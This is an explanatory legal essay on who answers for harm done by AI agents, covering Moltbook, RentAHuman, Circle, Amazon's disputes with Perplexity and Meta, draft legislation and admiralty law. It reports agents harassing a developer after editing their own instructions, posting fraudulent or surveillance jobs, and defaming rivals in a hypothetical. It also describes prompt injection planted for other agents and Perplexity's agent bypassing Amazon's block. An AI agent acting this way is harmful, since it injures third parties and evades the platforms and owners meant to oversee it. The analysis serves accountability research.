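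Removing an agent can also destroy evidence. Shambaugh recounts on The Shamblog that after the attack on him, he asked the operator to shut the agent down but asked GitHub not to delete its account, to preserve a public record. The manufacturer likewise needs Moltbook to hide the post from readers but keep a copy, along with the account's login records, for the court. A platform that treats the agent as the wrongdoer might reasonably think deleting it settles the matter.

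### Posing as someone else's agent

Every version of these terms assumes that someone can tell whose agent wrote a post, but nobody could for at least part of Moltbook's first week.

Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the company's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key to its database in code that any browser downloads. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts which records each visitor can reach, but Moltbook had not set up those restrictions. Anyone with the key could read 1.5 million API tokens, some 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, a few of which contained passwords for other companies' services. Anyone with a stolen token could post and send messages as the agent it belonged to.

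Visitors could also rewrite what agents had already posted. After Moltbook blocked access to the most sensitive records, Wiz found that it could still edit live posts and changed one to demonstrate this. Moltbook fixed the last flaw at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the problem independently. Wiz does not report that anyone used it to frame somebody else's agent, but the platform's records from that period are poor evidence of who posted what.

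If the child-seat post appeared on 31 January, the shop owner could say that an impostor wrote it, and the manufacturer could not disprove this from Moltbook's database alone. The best remaining evidence would be the agent's own logs, which are on the owner's computer. The March wording would not solve this problem, because it makes users responsible for "your AI agents", and an impostor's post is not something the owner's agent did. The manufacturer might then sue Moltbook for careless security. Section 230 might not block that claim, because it would concern the site's own conduct rather than a user's post. But a court would have to accept that Moltbook owed a duty of care to a company that had never used it.

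A simpler deception was for a person to pose as an AI agent, and Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to check. A Tsinghua University study that Shambaugh cites attributed 54% of Moltbook activity to humans posing as bots, though he notes that it was unclear whether they wrote the posts themselves or prompted agents to write them. Under the January terms, someone could type a defamatory post by hand and the site's rules would attribute it to the agent. The March wording is better here because the user answers to Moltbook for the account's agent no matter how independently it acted, so a user gains little by blaming it.

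### How much operators control

The March terms arguably assign responsibility to whoever controls the agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, reports that agents there follow text files written by humans, which set their beliefs, personality, topics and posting rules. The people who write these files can also change them. The study compares an agent to a "programmable persona" rather than an independent actor.

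Operators do not always write all of an agent's instructions. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had a personality file containing the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and its operator did not know when those lines had appeared. The standard version of the file includes text inviting the agent to edit it. The operator also said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and absorbed what it read there. Shambaugh thinks the most likely explanation is somewhere between an operator who set up a combative agent and an agent whose character drifted as it revised its own instructions.

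Strangers can influence an agent more directly. *When Agents Talk* describes people who bypassed Moltbook's check on agents and posted hidden instructions for other agents to follow, a technique called prompt injection. If such an instruction led the shop's agent to attack the child seats, the owner would still answer to Moltbook under the March terms, because the clause applies "irrespective of whether such actions or omissions were intended". The manufacturer's claim against the owner would be weaker, as with any hijacked agent.

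The contract makes the operator bear risks that other users create. Moltbook can see all the posts and could look for planted instructions, but it loses nothing under the contract if it doesn't. The terms give Meta very little incentive to keep the site clean, though it has other reasons to, such as its reputation.

### Responsibility without a duty to check

Other platforms have adopted similar wording. Since 9 October 2026, users of X have been responsible for "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf", according to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026). In March, GitHub replaced its enterprise terms with ones that make each customer solely responsible for any agent it creates and any ready-made agent template it installs from someone else.

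*Where Accountability Lives* searched GitHub's documents for 21 expressions of a duty to check AI output before using it. Nine appeared in the terms for individual users, who must review, test and validate what the AI produces. The enterprise documents imposed no such duty. Moltbook similarly replaced an instruction that owners monitor their agents with a statement that owners were solely responsible for them. Sole responsibility may still encourage supervision, since a careful owner will want to avoid paying for damage. This incentive is weaker for an owner with only $15,000 to lose, and outsiders lose a written standard of care that they could cite in court.

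Outsiders would gain more if platforms knew who their operators were. Moltbook displayed each owner's X username on the agent's profile, and operators still sign up through X. A username helps, but X accounts can be pseudonymous, so the manufacturer might need a court order to learn who is behind one. "Human verification" would help only if Moltbook checked the operator's identity, not just that a person was present.

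*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without relying on the platforms. It uses "canaries", distinctive markers that an agent picks up as it works, so that the company supplying its AI model can find the session and the customer account behind it. Operators would not have to register in advance or reveal their identity to everyone they deal with. The manufacturer could ask the supplier to look for the account that ran the shop's agent, or a court could order the supplier to do so. This works only when the agent uses a model on a supplier's servers. Shambaugh points out that open-source models already run on people's personal computers, where no supplier keeps a record, and he wants the law to make platforms trace agents to their owners.

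## RentAHuman, where agents hire people

Unlike the manufacturer in the child-seat case, who never agreed to anything, a person who takes a job from an AI agent has a contract. That should be a stronger position, as long as there is somebody on the other side of the contract. RentAHuman, which the engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026, is a marketplace where agents post jobs and people do them. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and lists example jobs such as inspecting a storefront, collecting a package or documenting an event.

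### How an agent hires someone

An agent connects to RentAHuman through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. According to the company's documentation, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, the agent can register itself with a name and an email address, with no human operator involved. Alternatively, it can generate a short code that its operator enters on the site to link the agent to the operator's account.

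But according to Open Skill Index's *Skills rentahuman*, a copy of the company's instructions for agents, posting a job requires a linked operator account. Those instructions may be older, since they give the number of workers as only about 500,000. If so, RentAHuman has dropped a requirement that tied every job to an account holder. Agents that register themselves may still face limits, because the documentation includes a tool for checking which actions an account is allowed to perform.

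Once it has an account, the agent searches profiles by skill, location and price. It can post a job, which the site calls a bounty, and choose among the applicants, or offer a job to one person directly. A single bounty can hire up to 500 people. For a direct offer from a standard account, the payment first goes into escrow, where a third party holds it until the work is done. The worker does the job and sends proof, such as photographs. The agent then approves it and releases the money. If the agent does nothing, the worker gets the money automatically two days after the deadline. If the agent objects, it can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator decides. Enterprise customers skip the escrow and pay after they confirm the work is complete.

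### Who the other party is

Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes the software as the client, which pays workers from its own digital wallet. RentAHuman says that agents "hire" and "manage" workers, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer. The lawyer thinks this wording avoids the first question in any contract dispute, which is who intended to be bound and whom the worker can sue. The candidates are the platform, the agent's developer and the company that owns the account.

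In the United States, at least, the law attributes a contract made by software to the person using it. RentAHuman's practical instructions fit this rule better than its slogans do. On the home page, "you" set the task, review the evidence and release the payment, though the agent can choose the worker. When an agent books a service, it receives a link to a payment page, and its operator pays to confirm the booking. So the hiring party is normally the operator, but the worker may see only the agent's name.

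The commentary compares all this to a story by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen. His 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* describes a "personless corporation" that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until nobody owns it. Outsiders hardly notice. The lawyer concludes that the law should look at where control actually lies, whatever the paperwork says. That is good advice here, where control usually lies with the operator. But the comparison is a little generous to AI agents. Unlike an AI agent, Dan-Cohen's company would still be a legal person with its own name and property, so an unpaid worker could sue it even if nobody owned or ran it.

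### What the jobs were

On 20 February 2026, when the marketplace was only weeks old, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every job shown in RentAHuman's public interface, which required no account, for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). They found 303 jobs, the oldest from 5 February. Each job's account identifier showed how the poster had connected. Posters used the website for 204 jobs and programmatic channels for the other 99 (32.7%), with 47 posted through MCP and 52 through API keys. The researchers call this share a lower bound because software can also operate a web browser. But people can use API keys too, so the share posted by AI agents could be below 32.7%.

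The two researchers labelled all the jobs separately, then settled their disagreements over 24 of them. They sorted the abusive jobs into six classes.

| Kind of abuse | Jobs | Example | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 12 | Phone a public library and report its opening hours | $10 |
| Account fraud | 8 | Open Gmail and Google Voice accounts in bulk | $13 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account, with 500 places available | $1 |
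| Referral fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link | $4 |
| Impersonation | 4 | Attend job interviews as someone else | $60 an hour |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes | $60 |

The classes of abuse total 35 jobs, about one in nine, although the researchers count 51 abusive jobs when they test screening rules. The median of $25 per worker in their summary covers all the jobs, and most kinds of abusive job paid less.

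Reconnaissance is the largest class, with 12 jobs, and the most debatable. Seven of the jobs came from one automated system that had people phone an organisation and report back. Another job sent someone to a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Neither task sounds sinister, but the same method could serve a worse purpose, and one job in this class did ask a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them.

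RentAHuman labeled the poster "human" for 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. Because these labels did not show who was hiring, Mehta and Deshkumar looked for signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Other accounts reused nearly identical titles, and some told workers to send results to an address that only works on the poster's own computer, a mistake a person would be unlikely to make.

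These signs are good evidence that software posted the jobs, but weak evidence of whether a person had decided on them. An account named "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programmer's code editor and perhaps without the programmer's knowledge. The Barcelona errand came from an account named "Clawdia". The researchers could not rule out that a person had directed both. Proving intent in court would require the operator's instructions and the agent's logs, which a marketplace listing does not include.

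### A worker who does the job and is not paid

One of the researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it and submitted a screenshot. The poster never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar call this "engage-then-ghost" and suspect it is widespread, because 35 of the 37 jobs marked as completed had no hired worker on record. That is fairly weak evidence, since posters might also close jobs for which they found no suitable applicant. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing.

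Suppose the shop owner's agent is hiring someone to take product photographs for $200. If it makes a direct offer from a standard account, the $200 is in escrow before the worker starts, so the worker gets the money even if the owner disappears. If the agent falsely complains that the photographs are blurred, RentAHuman's administrator decides the dispute, and the worker never has to find the owner or go to court.

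If the worker instead sends the photographs with an application that the agent ignores, there may be no money in escrow. There may also be no contract, because the agent invited applications and had not chosen anyone. A listing that promised payment to anyone who sent a photograph might count as an offer that the worker accepts by sending one, but few people would sue over $200, and fewer over the $1 for following a page. Some photo and data jobs on RentAHuman carry a similar risk, because people upload their files immediately instead of writing an application.

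Escrow also covers only the price of the job. In *AI is hiring*, Mixon (2026) asks who the employer is when a worker hired by an agent breaks an ankle photographing equipment in a warehouse. Employees generally have more protection than independent contractors, and courts disagree about which category gig workers fall into. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, as JURIST's commentary recounts, but an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. Mixon, a lawyer, thinks the case for employment is stronger when software specifies more exactly what a person must do. Even if that argument succeeded, the worker would still need to know who their employer was.

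### A job cut into innocent errands

The same commentary describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when the person leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. Each errand looks ordinary, and only the agent and its operator can see that together they track one person.

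The operator in that story is plainly to blame but hard to find. Blame is harder to place when the instruction was innocent too. Suppose the shop owner tells the agent only to win customers. The agent pays one person $10 to photograph the rival's child seat with a strap undone. It pays another to post the picture in a parents' group, and a third to phone the retailer and ask whether the seat has failed a safety test. The retailer cancels its order and the manufacturer loses $100,000. None of the workers knew the purpose, and the owner didn't know they existed.

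The manufacturer will probably find the caller first, because the caller is the person the retailer spoke to. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that workers may become unwitting accessories to fraud, and here someone who earned $10 might face a claim for $100,000. The owner is the better defendant, perhaps for negligence in letting an agent hire people unsupervised, but the manufacturer can collect only the owner's $15,000.

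Checking listings would not have prevented this. The researchers wrote seven simple screening rules for things like requests to open accounts or arrange payment elsewhere. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, with one false alarm, but they would probably do worse on new jobs because the researchers wrote them after labelling these ones. The rules also check each listing separately, and a question about a safety test is innocent by itself. RentAHuman could look for patterns across jobs posted from one account, but an agent can create several identities, and the busiest MCP account in the study had used three different names.

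### The case for the marketplace

In *RentAHuman*, a page published by its investor Y Combinator, the company predicts that AI will create demand for more human work and describes trials that include an AI-managed laundromat.

The better argument for accountability is that the marketplace keeps records. Each job leaves a listing, a price and an account, and often a card payment that can be traced to the operator. Someone who recruits helpers by private message leaves much less. Mehta and Deshkumar could do their study only because the listings were public. It also isn't clear that agents post abusive jobs more often than human clients do. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that classed about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, as abusive, though the definitions differ. They worry that RentAHuman removes the effort of recruiting, since software can hire strangers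 in many countries within minutes.

The records are of limited use to victims. If three strangers have watched someone's routine, that person may not know that a marketplace was involved, and cannot see who paid without a court order. RentAHuman could also make more use of its power to refuse people. When the Iranian lawyer signed up as a worker, the site blocked access to jobs because of the lawyer's country. But in February, a request for workers to create 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for its full run.

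### Circle's terms and the person who must accept them

Circle, the company behind the digital currency USDC, describes agents in the opposite way. Its Agent Platform provides wallets that agents can use to pay for online services. An agent could also pay a worker from such a wallet, although the platform is not a labour marketplace. Under Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026), dated 11 May, a natural person (a human being, not a company) must accept the terms as the "Responsible User" before any agent may use the platform. The agent acts "solely as a tool", which is also how DeMott classifies such software in Mik's review.

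This avoids the gap in SpaceMolt's terms, under which an operator could say that only the agent had agreed. If an agent accepts something on Circle's platform, its user has accepted it. The user is also responsible for what the agent does without specific instructions and for any further agents it creates. A person may sign up on behalf of a company and bind it, but under the terms the natural person is still "fully responsible", so it may be unclear whether an employee who sets up the account is liable for the company's debts.

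Circle also makes users responsible for oversight. They must set spending limits, verify what the agent does and watch the wallet for unintended payments. Moltbook dropped its much shorter duty to monitor. Circle does not verify agents and accepts no duty to supervise them or detect abnormal behaviour. It can reject requests or suspend an account, but it cannot reverse a payment once the blockchain has confirmed it. Its terms limit its liability to $250 and make users cover many claims that others bring against it.

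The "Responsible User" role protects workers less than its name suggests. The user makes these promises to Circle, and the terms do not commit Circle to telling an unpaid worker who that user is. Circle also does not hold the price of a job in escrow. Workers can be confident that the client will not reverse a payment they have received, but an unpaid worker has to find the client.

For the $200 photography job, RentAHuman's escrow is more useful to the worker than Circle's clause, because the worker gets paid without having to identify anyone. But if the worker breaks an ankle or receives a lawyer's letter about the child seats, they need the name of the person behind the agent. Neither RentAHuman, in its documentation, nor Circle, in its terms, promises to provide it.

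## Amazon's rules for agents and the fight over who may admit them

Amazon has a contract with every business that sells through its marketplace, so when a seller's software causes trouble, Amazon usually knows whom to hold responsible. Its rules for AI agents are mainly about oversight, because Amazon wants to be able to identify agents and block them. Shoppers have also begun using agents on Amazon, which has led to a court case over whether an agent needs the website's permission or only its user's.

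### The Agent Policy

On 17 February 2026, Amazon announced that it was adding an Agent Policy to the Business Solutions Agreement, the contract that sellers accept. The policy, in force from 4 March, covers automated software and AI agents that use Amazon's services. According to Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* (2026), an agent must clearly identify itself as an automated system, follow the policy at all times and stop accessing the services if Amazon asks it to.

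The notice addresses these duties to "all AI agents", but software cannot owe Amazon anything. Sellers owe the duties because they accepted the new terms by continuing to sell after 4 March. If a pricing tool ignores a request to stop, the seller has broken the agreement, even if another company wrote and runs the tool. On Amazon's forum, one seller complained that the change really affected software providers and asked whether Amazon had told them.

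Amazon can enforce the policy by cutting off the agent. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, notes that Amazon reserved this power without specifying a threshold or a process. Some sellers can appeal through Seller Challenge, a scheme that allows three disputes over enforcement decisions every six months. Amazon judges these disputes itself and promises an answer within 48 hours. It is unclear whether a seller can use the scheme to dispute the blocking of a tool as well as a penalty against the seller. After that, a seller can go to arbitration, but only alone, because the agreement waives class actions. The company that makes the tool has no appeal under the seller's contract.

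So far the policy's only documented effect on sellers is uncertainty. One seller asked whether it covered ordinary software that collects orders and sends tracking numbers. Another asked about GETIDA, a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon for sellers. Neither got an official reply in the thread, and the notice's link to the policy led to the wrong page. No seller seems to have publicly reported a penalty under the policy. Amazon may rarely use it, or may block software without penalising anyone.

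The law firm FBT Gibbons describes platform terms like these as private regulation. A platform writes the terms and can usually change them on its own, and a small merchant that depends on Amazon can neither negotiate them nor leave without serious harm. The firm acknowledges that defenders of platforms dispute this description and see the same terms as an ordinary use of property rights and freedom of contract. But it fits the Agent Policy fairly well, since Amazon makes the rule, decides who has broken it and hears the first appeal.

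The European Union limits this kind of power through its Platform-to-Business Regulation. Platforms must give at least 15 days' notice of new terms, or more if businesses need longer to adapt. They must give reasons for suspending a business, handle complaints and allow 30 days before ending the relationship entirely. Amazon announced its Agent Policy 15 days before it took effect, which would meet the European minimum only if sellers needed no extra time to adapt. FBT Gibbons notes that the United States has no comparable law.

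Suppose the shop owner in the child-seat case also sells on Amazon, and the agent puts its false claim about the rival's seats into one of the shop's listings. Amazon knows who the owner is and can order the agent to stop. The manufacturer is therefore better off than on SpaceMolt, where it would struggle to identify anybody. But the owner owes the duty to stop only to Amazon, so the manufacturer has to ask Amazon to give the order. Amazon may also be able to recover any costs from the owner. According to FBT Gibbons, merchants' indemnities to platforms are typically broad enough to cover harm by an agent that the merchant did not design or control. Amazon could then compete with the manufacturer for the owner's money, as Moltbook could.

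### Perplexity's shopping agent

The Agent Policy binds sellers, while shoppers agree to a separate contract, Amazon's Conditions of Use. The dispute over shoppers' agents began before the Agent Policy existed. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can shop for its user. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's own computer carries out these instructions using the user's Amazon account.

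PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's version of events. Amazon told Perplexity that agents in its store had to be transparent and that Comet's agent was not welcome there. On 19 August 2025 it put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that bypassed it. Amazon sued in November. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the complaint called this a trespass involving "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

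Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on California's equivalent. Under the federal law, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Comet had its users' permission to use their accounts, but not Amazon's.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably win its case against Perplexity and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation, barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. She relied on an earlier case against Power Ventures, whose website gathered people's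 social media accounts in one place. Power Ventures had its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. On that reasoning, a platform can refuse access even when the user has given permission.

The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. The three judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, and they did not decide whose permission counts. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the ruling's central sentence, which calls the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges found that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. They also applied the rule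 that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have made ordinary shoppers criminals.

This is close to the tribunal's reasoning about Air Canada's chatbot, but here it protects the company that built the software. If the agent is a tool the shopper uses, the shopper is the one breaking Amazon's rules. A footnote in the judgment leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where that leaves Perplexity's users. Goldman worries that websites will add more contractual barriers and that people will face legal claims for not checking whether a site allowed their software, but accepts that website owners need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic.

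The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as a protection for newcomers that offer people useful tools. The protection covers software that runs on the user's own machine, but many agents run on their developer's servers and visit websites from there. Goldman expects courts to examine exactly what each developer does and to treat some developers as the ones acting, with no clear line to guide them. Developers who want the protection therefore have a reason to move their agents onto users' computers, which may also move responsibility onto users.

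The judges said they had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation). So the ruling doesn't stop the child-seat manufacturer from suing the developer of the shop's agent if it can find a good legal ground.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The appeals judges had limited their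 decision to the evidence before them, so new facts about the servers could lead to a different ruling.

Amazon can enforce its contract terms more easily against its customers than against Perplexity. It can close a customer's account for using a forbidden agent. To win damages from Perplexity, it has to show that Perplexity itself agreed to the terms, or use another claim, such as wrongly inducing customers to break them.

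### Blocking an agent that gives no name

The evening before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant that Meta had just launched. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. According to Constantin, Amazon's complaints include that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords and that anything users share goes into secure storage.

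A website that wants to keep out automated visitors normally lists them by name in a file called robots.txt, which well-behaved software obeys. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Muse gave no name to list and that the Ninth Circuit had just made the hacking law unavailable to Amazon, so the company had only its contract with shoppers to rely on.

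Identification is useful to others besides Amazon. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by the lawyers Melcher, Culp and Harned, advises developers to make agents identify themselves, so that a platform can show its terms to the human behind the agent, and to log which terms the agent accepted. That would close the gap in SpaceMolt's terms. But the three lawyers also warn that a platform may object to an agent even when its user has authorised it. An agent that identifies itself is easier to exclude than one that passes for a person's browser, so if a platform uses an identification rule to exclude agents, the rule gives them a reason to hide.

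Amazon's best argument is a comparison with restaurants. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that apps offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps must. This is persuasive for an app that sells its own service on top of another company's, but less so for a shopper who already has access through an Amazon account and wants help using the website.

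Amazon also has commercial reasons to exclude agents that do no harm. Its advertising business earned $17.7 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025, PPC Land reports, and advertisements have little effect on software that goes straight to the cheapest product. Perplexity says the lawsuit was meant to suppress a competing product for this reason. Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, reached 300 million users in 2025 and, by the company's count, brought in $12 billion in extra sales. In May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which appears by default in the search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). One of Amazon's complaints about Muse was that it bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, which sounds more like a lost sales opportunity than a security problem.

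FBT Gibbons suggests that identification rules are legitimate if they have objective criteria, apply equally to everyone and carry proportionate penalties, but become a competitive weapon if the platform leaves the standard vague or enforces it selectively. Amazon's objection to stored passwords could pass that test if Amazon held its partners to the same standard. Its power to make any agent leave on request fails the test, at least as Amazon announced it, because there are no criteria for using it.

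Walmart has taken a more open approach. *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company began admitting shopping agents in October, with purchase approvals and privacy safeguards. So a large retailer can supervise agents without turning them away, although it is too early to know how well the safeguards work.

The user's permission has its own problems. On 30 November, Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reported a suit over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. If it doesn't, people have let the software see more than they meant to, and most could not have discovered this themselves. Amazon sees traffic from many agents and is probably better placed than any shopper to notice one that misbehaves, but it is a poor judge of whether a rival's agent should be allowed to stay.

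### A right to send an agent

In June 2026 the office of Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a discussion draft that would take most of this decision away from the platforms. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would apply to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. Users would have the right to appoint an agent to shop, post and manage settings on the same terms as the users themselves. Platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms, but could charge for unusually heavy traffic in proportion to its cost. A platform with its own agent would have to give rival agents equivalent access, so Amazon could not reserve the best connection for Alexa.

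The user's permission would then be enough, but only if the agent's provider had registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office says registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as the quiz app that Cambridge Analytica used to collect Facebook data. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved certification body would have 180 days to evaluate each registration.

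The draft would let a platform shut out an agent if the provider has not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or if the user has withdrawn consent. The platform may also refuse an agent that fails its security and privacy standards, but it has to file those standards publicly with the FTC and explain each refusal to the provider and the agency. The provider would get 14 days to fix the problem, a figure still in brackets in the draft, and the platform could keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider could then appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported.

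Under these rules, Amazon could exclude Muse if Meta had not registered or if Muse really stored passwords unsafely, but not for ignoring personalised recommendations. The draft therefore removes the worst incentive in Amazon's approach, since registering would give an agent access.

As a second layer of oversight, the FTC could deregister a provider that broke its duties, which would let every large platform refuse all of that provider's agents. This power is much stronger than Amazon's, perhaps too strong to use against a company with millions of customers, because they would all lose their agents at once.

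The duties protect the user. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense or cause the user foreseeable harm, and it must use reasonable care and keep real-time records of what it does. No contract can waive these duties. They come close to the loyalty that Riedl and Desai wanted developers to build into agents.

The manufacturer in the child-seat case would gain less. The draft counts a person who runs an agent on their own behalf as a provider, so the shop owner would have to register before sending an agent to a large social platform. The owner's name should then be on file with a federal agency, but the registration provisions do not guarantee outsiders access to it, and the name may be false even though the owner has vouched for it. One defamatory post would not count as repeated malicious activity, so the platform could not revoke the agent's access for that alone. It could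 still suspend the owner's account, as it could any other user's, because the draft gives agents no greater access than their users have.

The records would help only if they still existed. An agent must show them to its user on request, but it does not have to keep records that the user has told it to delete. A shop owner who expected a lawsuit could have reason to have them deleted early. The manufacturer harmed by the agent also could not complain to the FTC, because the draft's complaint procedure is open only to users, platforms and agents. The inclusion of agents is probably a drafting error, since the section-by-section summary refers to providers instead.

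The draft postpones the question of who pays for such harm. The FTC would set up a working group with other agencies to develop proposals on losses to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes. The manufacturer's claim would stay unchanged until the group reported.

### Authority that expires

Blycha and colleagues propose putting the controls on the agent itself. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026, builds on their proposed registry, which would tie each agent to an identified person or company. An agent without a clear owner could not be registered, and a registered agent would lose its authority when its credential lapsed.

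A registered agent would also carry what the paper calls smart legal instruments, which are contracts and rules that software can check each time the agent acts. The shop owner's instrument might forbid statements about the safety of competitors' products unless a person had approved them. The system would check the child-seat post against that clause before publishing it. This would work only if somebody had thought to include the clause and the software recognised the post as a safety claim. Recognising such a claim is harder than checking a spending limit.

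The expiry rule changes what happens when nobody is paying attention. Under Amazon's policy, an agent can carry on until Amazon notices it and tells it to go. Under AULA, an agent whose owner had died, gone bankrupt or forgotten about it would lose its authority without anyone having to notice. The agent that attacked Shambaugh ran for six more days while its operator did nothing, and a credential that needed daily renewal would have ended its authority sooner. (A law that gave agents a right to keep running would work against this kind of control.)

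An agent that loses its authority can keep running, so the loss matters only if websites, banks and other businesses turn away agents without a valid credential. Blycha and colleagues therefore want organisations to admit only registered agents and governments to make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. An agent that looks like an ordinary person's browser would still get through, as Muse did until Amazon detected it.

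An independent registry would not compete with the agents it admits, but it would need an appeal process at least as good as the one in Warner's draft. A mistaken revocation could shut an agent out of every business that relied on the registry, while a mistake by Amazon shuts an agent out of one store.

Registration might also make it easier to compensate victims. Blycha and colleagues argue that if the law made deployers liable without proof of fault, deployers would need infrastructure like this to manage the risk and insure against it. A registry could refuse any agent whose owner had no insurance, as many countries do with cars.

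## Ships that can be sued and seized

Registration helps an outsider only if they can find the registered owner and the owner can pay. Shipowners have posed this problem for centuries. A ship may damage a pier when its owner is on another continent or unknown to anyone in the port. Admiralty law, the branch of law that deals with ships, therefore lets the pier's operator bring an *action in rem*, a lawsuit against a thing, in this case the ship, which the court can seize and sell. (A lawsuit against a person or a company is an *action in personam*.) Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed something similar for AI agents without an identifiable owner.

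### From the claim form to the payment

Suppose the damage to the pier comes to $300,000. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 61* sets out England's court rules for admiralty claims. The pier's operator starts by filing a claim form against the ship, and the form does not have to name an owner. *Bring the vessel to court* (Corcione, 2013) quotes the English judge George Jessel, who said in 1881 that a claimant could win judgment against a ship "without a single person being named". Once the court has issued the form, the owner cannot defeat the claim by selling the ship.

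The operator can then apply to have the ship arrested. It must first search a register of cautions, in which owners promise to answer a claim and provide security for it. A claimant who arrests a ship despite a caution may have to compensate the owner. The Judiciary of England and Wales advises anyone considering an arrest to contact the Admiralty Marshal early. Only the Marshal or a substitute may arrest a ship, and nobody may then move it without the court's permission. Other creditors can arrest the same ship or file a notice against its release.

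An arrested ship earns nothing, so the owner usually wants it back quickly. The owner can get it released by providing security, typically an insurer's guarantee to pay if the claimant wins, and the ship sails while the lawsuit continues. The English court can order more security later, but the total cannot exceed the ship's value when it was arrested. American courts also require payment of the costs of keeping the ship, according to Chambers' *Shipping 2025* (2025).

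An owner who responds to the claim becomes a personal defendant as well. If the owner is personally liable, the claimant can pursue the owner's other property for anything the ship does not cover. If nobody responds, the claimant still has to prove its case and can collect only from the ship. An owner with an old ship and a large debt may therefore do better by staying silent and losing the ship.

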